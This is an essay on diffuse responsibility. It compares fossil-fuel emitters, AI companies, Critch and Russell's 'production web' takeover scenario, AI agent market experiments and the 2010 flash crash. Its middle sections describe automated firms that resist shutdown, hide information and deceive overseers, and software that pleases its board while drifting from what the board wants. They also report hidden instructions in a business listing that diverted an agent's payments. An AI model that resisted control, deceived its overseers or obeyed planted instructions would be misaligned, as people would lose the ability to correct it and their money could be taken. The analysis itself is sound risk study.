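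Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, took 226 heatwaves from an international disaster database and dropped 13, mostly because their statistical model fitted them poorly. They found that climate change had made all the other 213 hotter and more likely. Of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, they attributed 0.67°C to 180 producers, including 0.33°C to the largest 14. The 180 producers' emissions also accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity.

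Even the smallest producer's emissions were enough to make 16 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. For the largest, the former Soviet Union, the number was 53. If a heatwave was almost impossible before industrialisation, a tiny increase in its probability can multiply that probability 10,000 times. The counts also overlap heavily, since 180 producers with at least 16 heatwaves each would otherwise make at least 2,880 heatwaves. The result is good evidence that small producers contributed to real disasters, but it does not show how to divide responsibility for those disasters among producers.

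### Two factories and one river

Two parties can both be responsible for the same harm, so overlapping responsibility need not be a mistake in the accounts. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Two factories pollute a river and the fish die, but the fish would have survived if only one factory had polluted it. Jiang and Naumov use a definition under which an agent is responsible for a harm if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever anyone else did. Either factory could have saved the fish by keeping its waste out of the river, so both are responsible, and neither is less responsible because the other also polluted.

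The answer changes if one factory's waste is enough to kill the fish. When both factories pollute, neither could have saved the fish by stopping, so by the same definition no one is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. Most people would hesitate to acquit two factories that each released a lethal dose, which suggests that the definition captures only part of what we mean by responsibility. Jiang and Naumov also mention the view that an agent is responsible if its own action was enough to guarantee the harm.

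Climate change differs from both versions because warming can be partly prevented. Chevron could not have prevented climate change, but on Callahan and Mankin's figures it could have prevented about a fortieth of a degree of warming. So each producer could have prevented its own share of the harm, even though none could have prevented the whole. This assumes that no other company would have sold the fuel instead.

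### If one producer stops

The oil industry's best defence is that fuel buyers don't care whose oil they burn. If Chevron had never drilled a well, motorists would still have wanted petrol, the price would have risen a little, and other companies would have drilled more. On the structural view of risk, too, demand for energy and the lack of a carbon price cause the emissions, and removing one company would mainly change who sells the fuel. Callahan and Mankin don't test this claim, because they hold the global oil trade constant when they remove a company's emissions.

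In most markets, though, rivals replace only part of what a producer withdraws. Suppose a company takes 100 barrels off the market. The price rises until rivals' extra output and buyers' reduced consumption add up to 100 barrels. If rivals pump 60 more barrels and buyers do without 40, the world burns 40 fewer barrels. In general, the share that stays unburned is *d* / (*d* + *s*), where *d* measures how strongly buyers respond to the price and *s* how strongly rival producers do. Rivals would replace every barrel only if buyers ignored the price, or if rivals could supply any amount at the existing price.

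Economists have estimated these responses for oil. Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions*, calculated that each additional barrel produced because of a proposed pipeline from Canada would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. In 2018 they estimated that each barrel California left in the ground would reduce world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. As an illustration, if those shares applied to Chevron's whole history, its absence would have avoided roughly $0.4 trillion to $1.2 trillion of heat damage instead of $1.98 trillion. The avoided damage might have been even smaller, because rivals would have had a century, rather than a few years, to replace Chevron's production.

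In a case against Shell, the Court of Appeal in The Hague had to consider whether competitors would replace the fuel the company stopped selling. A lower court had ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, including those from the fuel it sells. In November 2024 the appeal judges held that Shell does have a duty to limit its emissions, but they cancelled the order. They reasoned that Shell could meet much of the target by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, and that competitors would then take over those sales. This reasoning is convincing for resale, where a rival needs little more than a contract, but less so for production, where a rival needs a new oil field that may cost more to develop.

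The replacement argument also does not excuse lobbying and denial. In the earlier example, a hundred firms each gain by doing shared damage that a tax would stop. A firm that continues the damage can reasonably say it is caught in a collective action problem if it campaigns for the tax, but if it campaigns against the tax, it is helping to keep the problem in place. ExxonMobil may be right that other companies would have sold the oil, but that does not explain why it misled people about the climate.

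### What the courts have decided

In May 2025, Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and that none of those had led to liability damages. Later that month, a German appeal court dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the power company RWE because it considered the risk of a glacial lake flooding his house too low. But the judges accepted that a large emitter could, in principle, have to pay a share of the cost of protecting someone in a distant country.

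On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the highest court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change, after a campaign that Pacific island students started and the government of Vanuatu took up. According to Foster (2025), a law professor at the University of Auckland, the ICJ held that states must do their utmost to limit climate change, including by acting on both fossil fuel production and consumption. The Environmental Law Institute's *Unpacking the ICJ's Recent Opinion on Climate Change* explains that a state can itself be in breach if it allows private companies to pollute without adequate controls. The judges also considered attribution science advanced enough to support findings of causation. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) report that those harmed may be entitled to reparations.

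The opinion was unanimous. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, adds that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, not only to the neighbours they damage. However, advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerns states, so it will affect companies only if governments or national courts act on it.

Some courts have since ruled against companies or governments, on narrower grounds than responsibility for past damage. In October 2025 a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers with claims about becoming carbon neutral. In January 2026 a court in The Hague held that the Dutch state had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island. In the United States, the Supreme Court agreed in early 2026 to consider whether federal law blocks a suit by Boulder County, Colorado, against ExxonMobil and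 Suncor. The ruling could affect similar cases, such as Multnomah County, Oregon's $50 billion claim over the 2021 heatwave, which Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* describes.

None of these rulings ordered an oil company to pay for the warming its products caused, but courts have moved away from the idea that no one is responsible for a harm with many contributors. The remaining disputes are about how much each party owes, from what date, and whether judges or legislators should decide.

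### AI companies and the oil industry's example

AI researchers have drawn on this history most directly when discussing the political power of oil companies. In *TASRA*, their taxonomy of AI risks, Critch and Russell (2023) use the fossil fuel industry to explain how something as diffuse as an industry could threaten the world. They argue that people built this industry yet find it "very difficult to shut down or even regulate", because oil companies in many countries have interfered with regulation. They suggest that an AI industry could behave similarly but much faster. They are mainly concerned about a future network of companies that AI systems run without people, but oil companies had enough money and motive to influence governments without automation.

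Critch and Russell make this comparison under diffusion of responsibility, but their taxonomy also includes wilful indifference, in which creators knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. They give pollution as an example of wilful indifference. The fossil fuel industry fits both categories. Their decision tree assigns each risk to only one, and its first test is whether a unified group is primarily accountable, so a case in which many separate companies each knew about the danger ends up under diffusion. Readers could easily take that label to mean that none of the companies had behaved badly.

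AI companies have begun to spend heavily on politics, though they don't all want the same thing. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to shield AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future says it wants one national framework instead of many state laws. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta also set up super PACs in 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

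Anthropic, another frontier developer, took the other side. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both actions could also serve Anthropic's interests, since a company may welcome rules that it already follows and its rivals do not. Even so, companies under similar competitive pressure made opposite political choices, which suggests that the pressure did not determine those choices.

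The comparison with ExxonMobil is weakest on what the companies know about the danger. Oil executives publicly cast doubt on a danger that their own scientists had measured, whereas several AI executives signed a public statement in 2023, quoted by Critch and Russell, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Exxon's scientists could also project warming of 0.20°C per decade and later check that figure against measured temperatures, while estimates of catastrophic risk from AI still rest largely on judgement.

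Executives who have signed such a warning could hardly claim afterwards that no one could have foreseen the harm. They might still say truthfully that no one intended it, and that no single company could have prevented it by stopping. Oil companies can say both things about climate change. Neither statement rules out responsibility, because a company also chooses how much it adds to the danger and whether to support or resist rules that would restrain both itself and its competitors.

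## The production web: automated companies competing beyond human control

People run oil companies, so a government can regulate the companies or take them to court. Critch and Russell wrote a fictional story about what could happen if software ran most companies instead. In the story, automated companies form a "production web", supplying one another and no longer needing people. The story is meant to show how ordinary competition could lead to human extinction, which the example of climate change does not show.

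The story illustrates the first type in their taxonomy of harms that AI could do to a whole society. The taxonomy classifies each harm using up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, stopping at the first "no".

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
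| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

A "yes" to the last question gives a sixth type, state weaponisation. The method comes from safety engineers, who look for every way a machine could fail by asking questions whose answers cover all cases. Critch and Russell admit that covering all cases does not make a taxonomy useful, since one could also sort harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might help. The first question comes before the others because the later ones ask what the creators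 expected or intended, and several companies that build different systems for different purposes may have no shared intention.

Apart from a brief mention of the 2010 stock market "flash crash", their examples of the first type are fictional. In one, employers use a free prediction tool to avoid hiring people it predicts will be arrested. Some of those people cannot find work and turn to theft. The police use the same tool, so they watch the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them, which makes the tool's predictions look correct. The production web extends this kind of loop from one group of people to everyone.

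### How people lose control in the story

The story begins when researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing companies turn it into "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can supervise their staff directly, and it takes over the managers' jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's. One company adapts it for engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

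At first, life gets better in almost every country. Goods become cheaper, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Some companies keep human workers on principle, but they can't match their rivals' prices. Eventually almost every company either automates fully or closes.

Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can make everything they need, though they still sell cheap goods to the rest of the world.

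Nobody knows exactly what these companies are pursuing. Their software learned by imitating human business leaders, so it acts on some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. That mixture is encoded in numbers that people cannot interpret, and auditors find no paper trail they can follow. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

By the time people are sure the companies are harming them, they depend on those companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and end up guarding the trees. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. In the best ending, people agree to stop the companies and endure decades of hardship, possibly with famine. In the worst, they go to war with the companies or die before they can organise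 a defence.

Critch and Russell's analysis of the story has four points:

1. AI spread at a time when it was helping its users.
2. People gradually handed over control, because competition favoured companies that automated their own work and dealt with other automated companies.
3. People could not agree on when, or how far, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the companies could supply one another, neither production nor sales gave them a reason to protect human well-being, and they eventually became harmful.

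The fourth point is the least secure. A bakery that poisons its customers loses sales. Companies that don't need human customers would not have that reason to be careful, but they would still answer to owners, who want to benefit from them, and to governments, which can shut them down. The catastrophe would happen only if both of these checks failed too.

### A process that continues whoever takes part

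Critch had published four earlier versions of the story in March 2021, in a forum post called *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. All four end in human extinction. Software takes over management first in one version and engineering first in another. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. In the fastest, programs that trade in a digital currency begin to cover the Earth with factories in their second year.

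Critch varied the details to show that the outcome might not depend on them. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front, and changing the whole group's plan may even be easier than stopping one member from going. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that we may learn more about such outcomes from the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies and how governments regulate it, than from the choices of particular firms. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* equates this idea with the avalanche that any one of many people could set off.

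If the story came true, one could say that many agents together destroyed humanity, or that competitive pressure did. Critch thinks both explanations would be right, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. But the first suggests building AI systems with a strong preference against harming people, while the second suggests weakening the competitive pressure, for example by finding new ways for companies to cooperate.

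The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of that post is about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are not. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well. A police force could use it to reduce reported crime, but reports would fall whether criminals stopped offending or people just stopped complaining. In Christiano's story, companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and influencing regulators. The companies' shareholders try to do something useful with the money, but their advisers deceive them about what it has achieved.

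For a while, people notice such failures and correct them. Eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to follow, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. A reply under the post added that armies would also be automated by then, so people could not retake control by force. In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes because almost everyone "doing anything in the world", by which he mostly meant AI systems, would oppose reversing them.

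Christiano described this as what might happen if people failed to solve "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. In his scenario, misalignment causes the gradual catastrophe, though competition makes it worse.

### Where the story resembles emissions

A company that lets software make its decisions saves money, as a power company does by burning cheap coal, and neither wants the eventual result. In slower versions of the production web, as with climate change, the harm takes many years to become obvious.

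Companies that hold back from automating face stronger pressure than countries that cut emissions. A country that cuts its emissions bears a cost but survives, and warming slows in proportion to the cut. In Critch and Russell's story, a company that keeps its human managers goes out of business and automated rivals take its customers, so its restraint achieves nothing. This assumes that rivals can expand quickly. Software can be copied quickly, but mines and power stations take years to build, so a cautious company might last longer than it does in the story.

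The harm also builds up differently. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, but the first thousand automated companies might do no harm while they still needed human customers, workers or suppliers. The danger comes at a tipping point, when the companies can do without people, so a government that watched only for damage would have little warning.

Critch and Russell compare the harms in their stories with lead in food. No single meal contains enough lead to notice, but small amounts add up to widespread mental health problems, which regulation now largely prevents. They propose regulating algorithms in a similar way. Companies would report how much computing power they use, and an oversight body would check whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. But a country that keeps lead out of its food protects its own citizens whatever other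 countries do. One of Critch's 2021 versions is closer to the politics of climate change, because countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

The most important difference from climate change is that automated companies with goals of their own might resist attempts to correct the problem, and no human executive would be able to call them off. They might hide information, influence politicians or defend their factories. Carbon dioxide does not resist climate policy, and although oil companies do, people run them.

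### Whether the story needs misaligned systems

Several critics of the 2021 post, including Christiano, asked why the companies stop serving their owners. If each company's software tried to give shareholders what they want, it would still automate, trade with other automated companies and compete hard. But it would also spend the proceeds on things shareholders value, including drinking water and breathable air, and warn the board if the company was helping to cause a disaster. Software that did neither, Christiano argued, would be misaligned in the usual sense. Competition would explain only why people gave it so much power. The story partly supports the critics, because people in it realise that the companies have objectives "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being".

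Christiano also doubted that competition would put humane companies at a severe disadvantage. Suppose that wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owners reinvest. Most owners reinvest 99%, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. When the other owners' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the group's has grown 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900-fold. The group is less than a third behind, despite spending five times as large a share of its income. Christiano's own rough estimate was that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half, which would still leave it very rich.

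Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first consults its board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them, even after it warns that the board will like its decisions less. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Each system follows its instructions, yet all the companies drift away from what people want. Critch warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "perfectly aligned", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. This calculation assumes that small errors compound and nobody corrects them, but well-aligned software would presumably help to correct them.

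Christiano answered that software which keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment, so part of the dispute is about what "misalignment" means. The practical question is whether researchers should work mainly on making AI systems do what their users want or on helping companies and countries reach agreements. Critch wanted more work on agreements.

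Critch is right that a bad collective outcome does not require a misaligned agent, as the example of the hundred firms in the first section shows. But an honest adviser would have told each of those firms to support an enforceable pact. For aligned software to let humanity die out, its warnings would have to fail everywhere, even though the firms' owners would die too.

Another critic thought that governments would act on such warnings. A few of them control much of the world's economy and most of its military power, and they have regulated companies for far less serious reasons than imminent extinction. The critic compared their likely motive to the one that has kept them from nuclear war, rather than to the altruism that climate policy requires. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died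 out.

The critics have the better argument about extinction, because it is hard to imagine software serving its owners well while those owners run out of oxygen. Their argument is less reassuring for people who own no shares. Software that served its owners well could still take other people's jobs, land and water, just as the firms in the first section could gain at the expense of bystanders. This could happen without misalignment, and it is closer to what happens with fossil fuels.

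### What AI agents do in markets so far

Some parts of the story now have supporting evidence. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) described AI agents that browse shops for consumers and others that answer customers' questions for companies such as Amazon and Expedia. At that time, the agents usually represented one side of a sale and dealt with people or ordinary websites on the other. They ran errands or gave advice, which is much less than managing a company. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), agents now have standard ways to reach a service, pay for it and prove who they are, but none for deciding which agent gets a resource that many of them want.

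Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents did both the buying and the selling. In the larger version, 100 agents bought from 300 others that represented invented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The buying agent could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. Its score was the value of the purchase minus the price, and a purchase that lacked anything the customer needed was worth nothing. For example, if the items usually cost $20, a suitable order was worth $40, so buying it for $18 scored 22. Buying an unsuitable order for $15 scored minus 15.

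When Bansal and colleagues showed the agents the three best matches for each request, two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the best possible total score. The agents did less well when they had to search for themselves. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total score fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some models were also easy to trick. False instructions hidden in a business's description often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt at manipulation.

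The result most relevant to the production web is that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimated that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, far more than it could gain through price or quality. In a real market with buyers like these, a restaurant owner who answered messages herself would lose most of her sales to automated competitors, even if her food was better and cheaper. Critch and Russell expected fast companies to prefer dealing with other fast companies, and this is one way that could happen, although here the preference comes from a flaw in the buyers rather than any real benefit of speed. Models released since then may compare offers more carefully.

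A smaller trial used real goods. In December 2025, according to NDTV, the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend in an online market with one another. Its Claude models interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the agents completed 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in a week, without human input at any step.

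In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, AI agents traded for employees, and some employees had a stronger model than others. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45, when the average sale was about $22. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were doing worse. Between companies, a gap of that size could decide which ones survive, even if nobody noticed it. All the participants worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, so outsiders might be less willing to delegate.

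Agents may also be slower than people to leave a bad market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic often does. Compared with people in an earlier experiment with the same rules, the agents took part more often and concentrated their trade on fewer sellers. Some buyers kept returning even when they would have earned more by staying out. This slightly strengthens Critch's idea that a process can continue after it stops benefiting its participants, but the agents' behaviour varied with the objectives they had received.

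None of these experiments tests whether competition removes companies that keep human managers. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace could not grow, fail or learn from earlier sales, and nobody in Anthropic's trial ran a company. *Diagon* (2026) comes a little closer by simulating a market in which agents pay one another for work over many rounds. One version replaces agents more quickly, to test whether the market still produces good work when they cannot expect to stay long. Another tells agents which family of AI models they are dealing with, to test whether they favour their own.

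There is no direct evidence yet for the later steps. No group of automated companies can supply all its own needs, and none has used up resources that people depend on or prevented its owners from shutting it down. A long fall in the share of production that eventually becomes something people use would be a more worrying sign than trade between automated companies. Such trade would not by itself show that the story was coming true, because a steelworks already sells almost nothing directly to households.

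## The 2010 flash crash: harm at machine speed

Companies that run without people are still fiction, but computers already do much of the trading on stock markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell within minutes to about 9% below the previous day's close, then regained most of the loss in less than half an hour. This "flash crash" is the one real event that Critch and Russell use to illustrate diffusion of responsibility. In their account, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

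Most of that trillion was a loss on paper. Shareholders who didn't sell had nearly all of it back by the end of the afternoon, and those who sold at the bottom lost money to those who bought. The crash matters here because its harm was immediate and sudden, unlike climate damage, which is delayed and gradual.

### From the sale to the recovery

In September 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash. It traces the trouble to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 contracts, each worth a little over $50,000, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

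| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company's program starts selling the 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000. The price falls by 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
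| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have dwindled to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the plunge. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the halt, or roughly 2,700 a minute. Earlier in the year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in a similar sale, or at most 250 a minute, using both human traders and programs that factored in price and time. The program it used on 6 May was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

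That rule produced a feedback loop:

1. The program sold contracts, and high-frequency traders bought some of them.
2. These traders avoid large holdings, so they soon sold the contracts on, often to one another.
3. Each resale added to the trading volume, although nobody new wanted to keep the contracts.
4. Higher volume made the program sell faster.
5. The price fell, other buyers withdrew, and each further sale pushed the price down more.

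If 100 contracts change hands ten times in a minute, the volume is 1,000, and the rule calls for the sale of 90 more. If the first buyer had kept them, the rule would have called for the sale of only 9. The agencies' summary, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), warns that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market has enough buyers.

Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares. Many firms' computers then automatically paused trading because prices had moved so far, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume. In the meantime, some shares had almost no buyers. Customers' orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers as low as a cent or as high as $100,000 that market makers never expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices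 at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

People did reverse some of the damage, as Critch and Russell write, but software had stopped the plunge before anyone could discuss it. The cancellations were also incomplete. An investor whose $50 share sold for $19 got it back, while one whose $50 share sold for $21 did not.

### A culprit five years later

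In *Crash Cart*, a statement issued the day after the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said, "There was no one culprit." Many people blamed high-frequency traders anyway. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested this with records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how often the accounts traded and how little they held.

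The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how the accounts' holdings moved with the price from second to second, and found that this relationship did not change significantly while the price was falling, though slower market makers did change their behaviour. In a 2014 draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. They were more cautious in the published version, making no causal claim about prices and holdings because each affects the other.

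This finding partly clears the high-frequency traders of blame, but it is not reassuring about the market. They traded on 6 May roughly as they did every day, and that helped turn a large sale into a crash.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. A large offer to sell makes others expect the price to fall, and the spoofer can profit when they react. According to the CFTC, his program kept up to $200 million of such orders in the market for more than two hours on 6 May 2010, making up at least a fifth of all offers to sell E-minis. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement, taking into account his help to prosecutors.

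Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not that he caused the crash. By the CFTC's own account, he switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), found the trading data inconsistent with spoofing as the cause. They attributed the crash to market conditions and the way the fund company sold. Sarao may still have made an unsettled market slightly more fragile.

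Even if Sarao had not traded that day, the fund's program would still have had to sell 75,000 contracts, and it would still have sold faster as volume rose. If the fund had instead sold over five hours, as it had before, there would probably have been no crash that afternoon. One actor's restraint could therefore have prevented this crash, which is not true of climate change. But the market would have remained just as vulnerable to the next careless seller, and in that respect the crash resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche.

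Finding a culprit thus changes our account of blame more than our account of the market's structure. Some people behaved badly or carelessly, but nobody, including Sarao, seems to have wanted a crash, so the harm had no villain in the sense of someone who intended it. Spoofing also depends on the structure, because it works only if other traders' programs react to orders that may be false. Prices of US government bonds lurched in a similar way in October 2014, before Sarao's arrest, and such events continued after it. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that they may be part of a "new normal".

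### Circuit breakers and how they have worked

Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC had approved the first circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% in five minutes. A ban on stub quotes took effect on 6 December 2010, according to The Trade. From 2013 exchanges replaced the circuit breakers with a system called limit up–limit down. It blocks trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of that range.

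The US also had market-wide circuit breakers, which exchanges had adopted in 1988 after the 1987 crash. They did not trip in 2010 because the market fell by less than the 10% needed to trigger them. Under the revised rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

These repairs were possible because two agencies in one country had authority over all the markets involved, everyone could see the prices, and the worst trades could be undone. These conditions have little to do with speed. The rules also dealt with the collective action problem. Each trader gains by selling before the others do, but a halt stops everybody at once, so nobody loses by waiting.

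The new system did badly in its first severe test. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reports that on 24 August 2015 the E-mini reached its 5% limit before the stock market opened, and the exchange paused trading in it from 9:25 to 9:30. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 19% of exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share) fell by 20% or more that day. One financial adviser's clients lost $5.5 million in the first three minutes of trading.

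The safeguards made some of this worse. If a fund had no opening trade, the system used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell as the fund's starting price. Suppose a fund is worth $48, but the only offers are to buy at $10 and to sell at $50. The midpoint is $30, so the system would block a trade at the correct price. An SEC paper summarises a later analysis by the exchanges, which found that most trading halts affected securities without an opening trade. The exchanges changed the rule in July 2016, less than a year after the failure.

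The market-wide breakers tripped four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the breakers had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges wrote the report with advice from large trading firms, so they were judging their own system. Its timeline supports a more modest conclusion. A pause can break a feedback loop among traders, but it can't change bad news about a pandemic. On 16 March, the market fell by 7% within one second of opening, before most shares in the index had traded, and it closed 12% down despite the halt.

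### AI trading and the next crash

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, considered more capable successors in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025). It warned that if many firms relied on the same AI models or data, they might take similar positions and sell at the same time under stress. Trading systems might also learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, without any person intending this. They could also learn to coordinate with one another.

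These warnings are about what could happen, not about crashes that AI has caused. In a survey the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, British financial firms classed only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous, though the share may well have risen since. A circuit breaker would also work against a crash that AI systems started, because it responds to the price no matter who is selling. It would be less effective against systems that had learned its thresholds and traded to exploit them. Human traders may do this too, by rushing to sell as a halt approaches.

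### What speed changes

A fast harm is harder to stop while it is happening but easier to learn from afterwards. The 2010 crash left no time to deliberate, but repairs began within weeks because everyone could see the damage and investigators had records of the trades that led to it. The failure of August 2015 also led to a specific correction within a year. Governments have had decades of warning about climate change and have used them badly. A government that changes its climate policy has to wait much longer to see the effect on temperatures, and the people who made the decision may have left office by then.

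People can learn from a crash only if they survive it. The flaw in US market safeguards that came to light in 2015 cost some investors savings, but the markets could recover. If an AI system escaped human control and no one could regain it, clear evidence of what had gone wrong would be of little use.

The vulnerability behind a fast harm may also develop slowly. The 2010 crash lasted minutes, but trading firms had spent years automating their work and coming to depend on one another's programs. This gradual change resembles the build-up of emissions, but a fragile market can look healthy until the day it fails, as the production web can before its tipping point.

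Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make the best-known argument from speed in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which first circulated in 2023. They write that climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They think AI systems could surpass people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. Krueger and Russell are among the co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their views. The argument also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, which the climate comparison can't supply. But even someone who doubts the forecast might accept that thirty years of negotiation would be a poor plan for a technology that changes every few months.

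Bengio and colleagues propose policies that work much like a circuit breaker. They would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress slows. Governments would argue about the rules before an emergency, while there is time. The five-second halt in 2010 worked because the exchange had decided beforehand when to stop trading.

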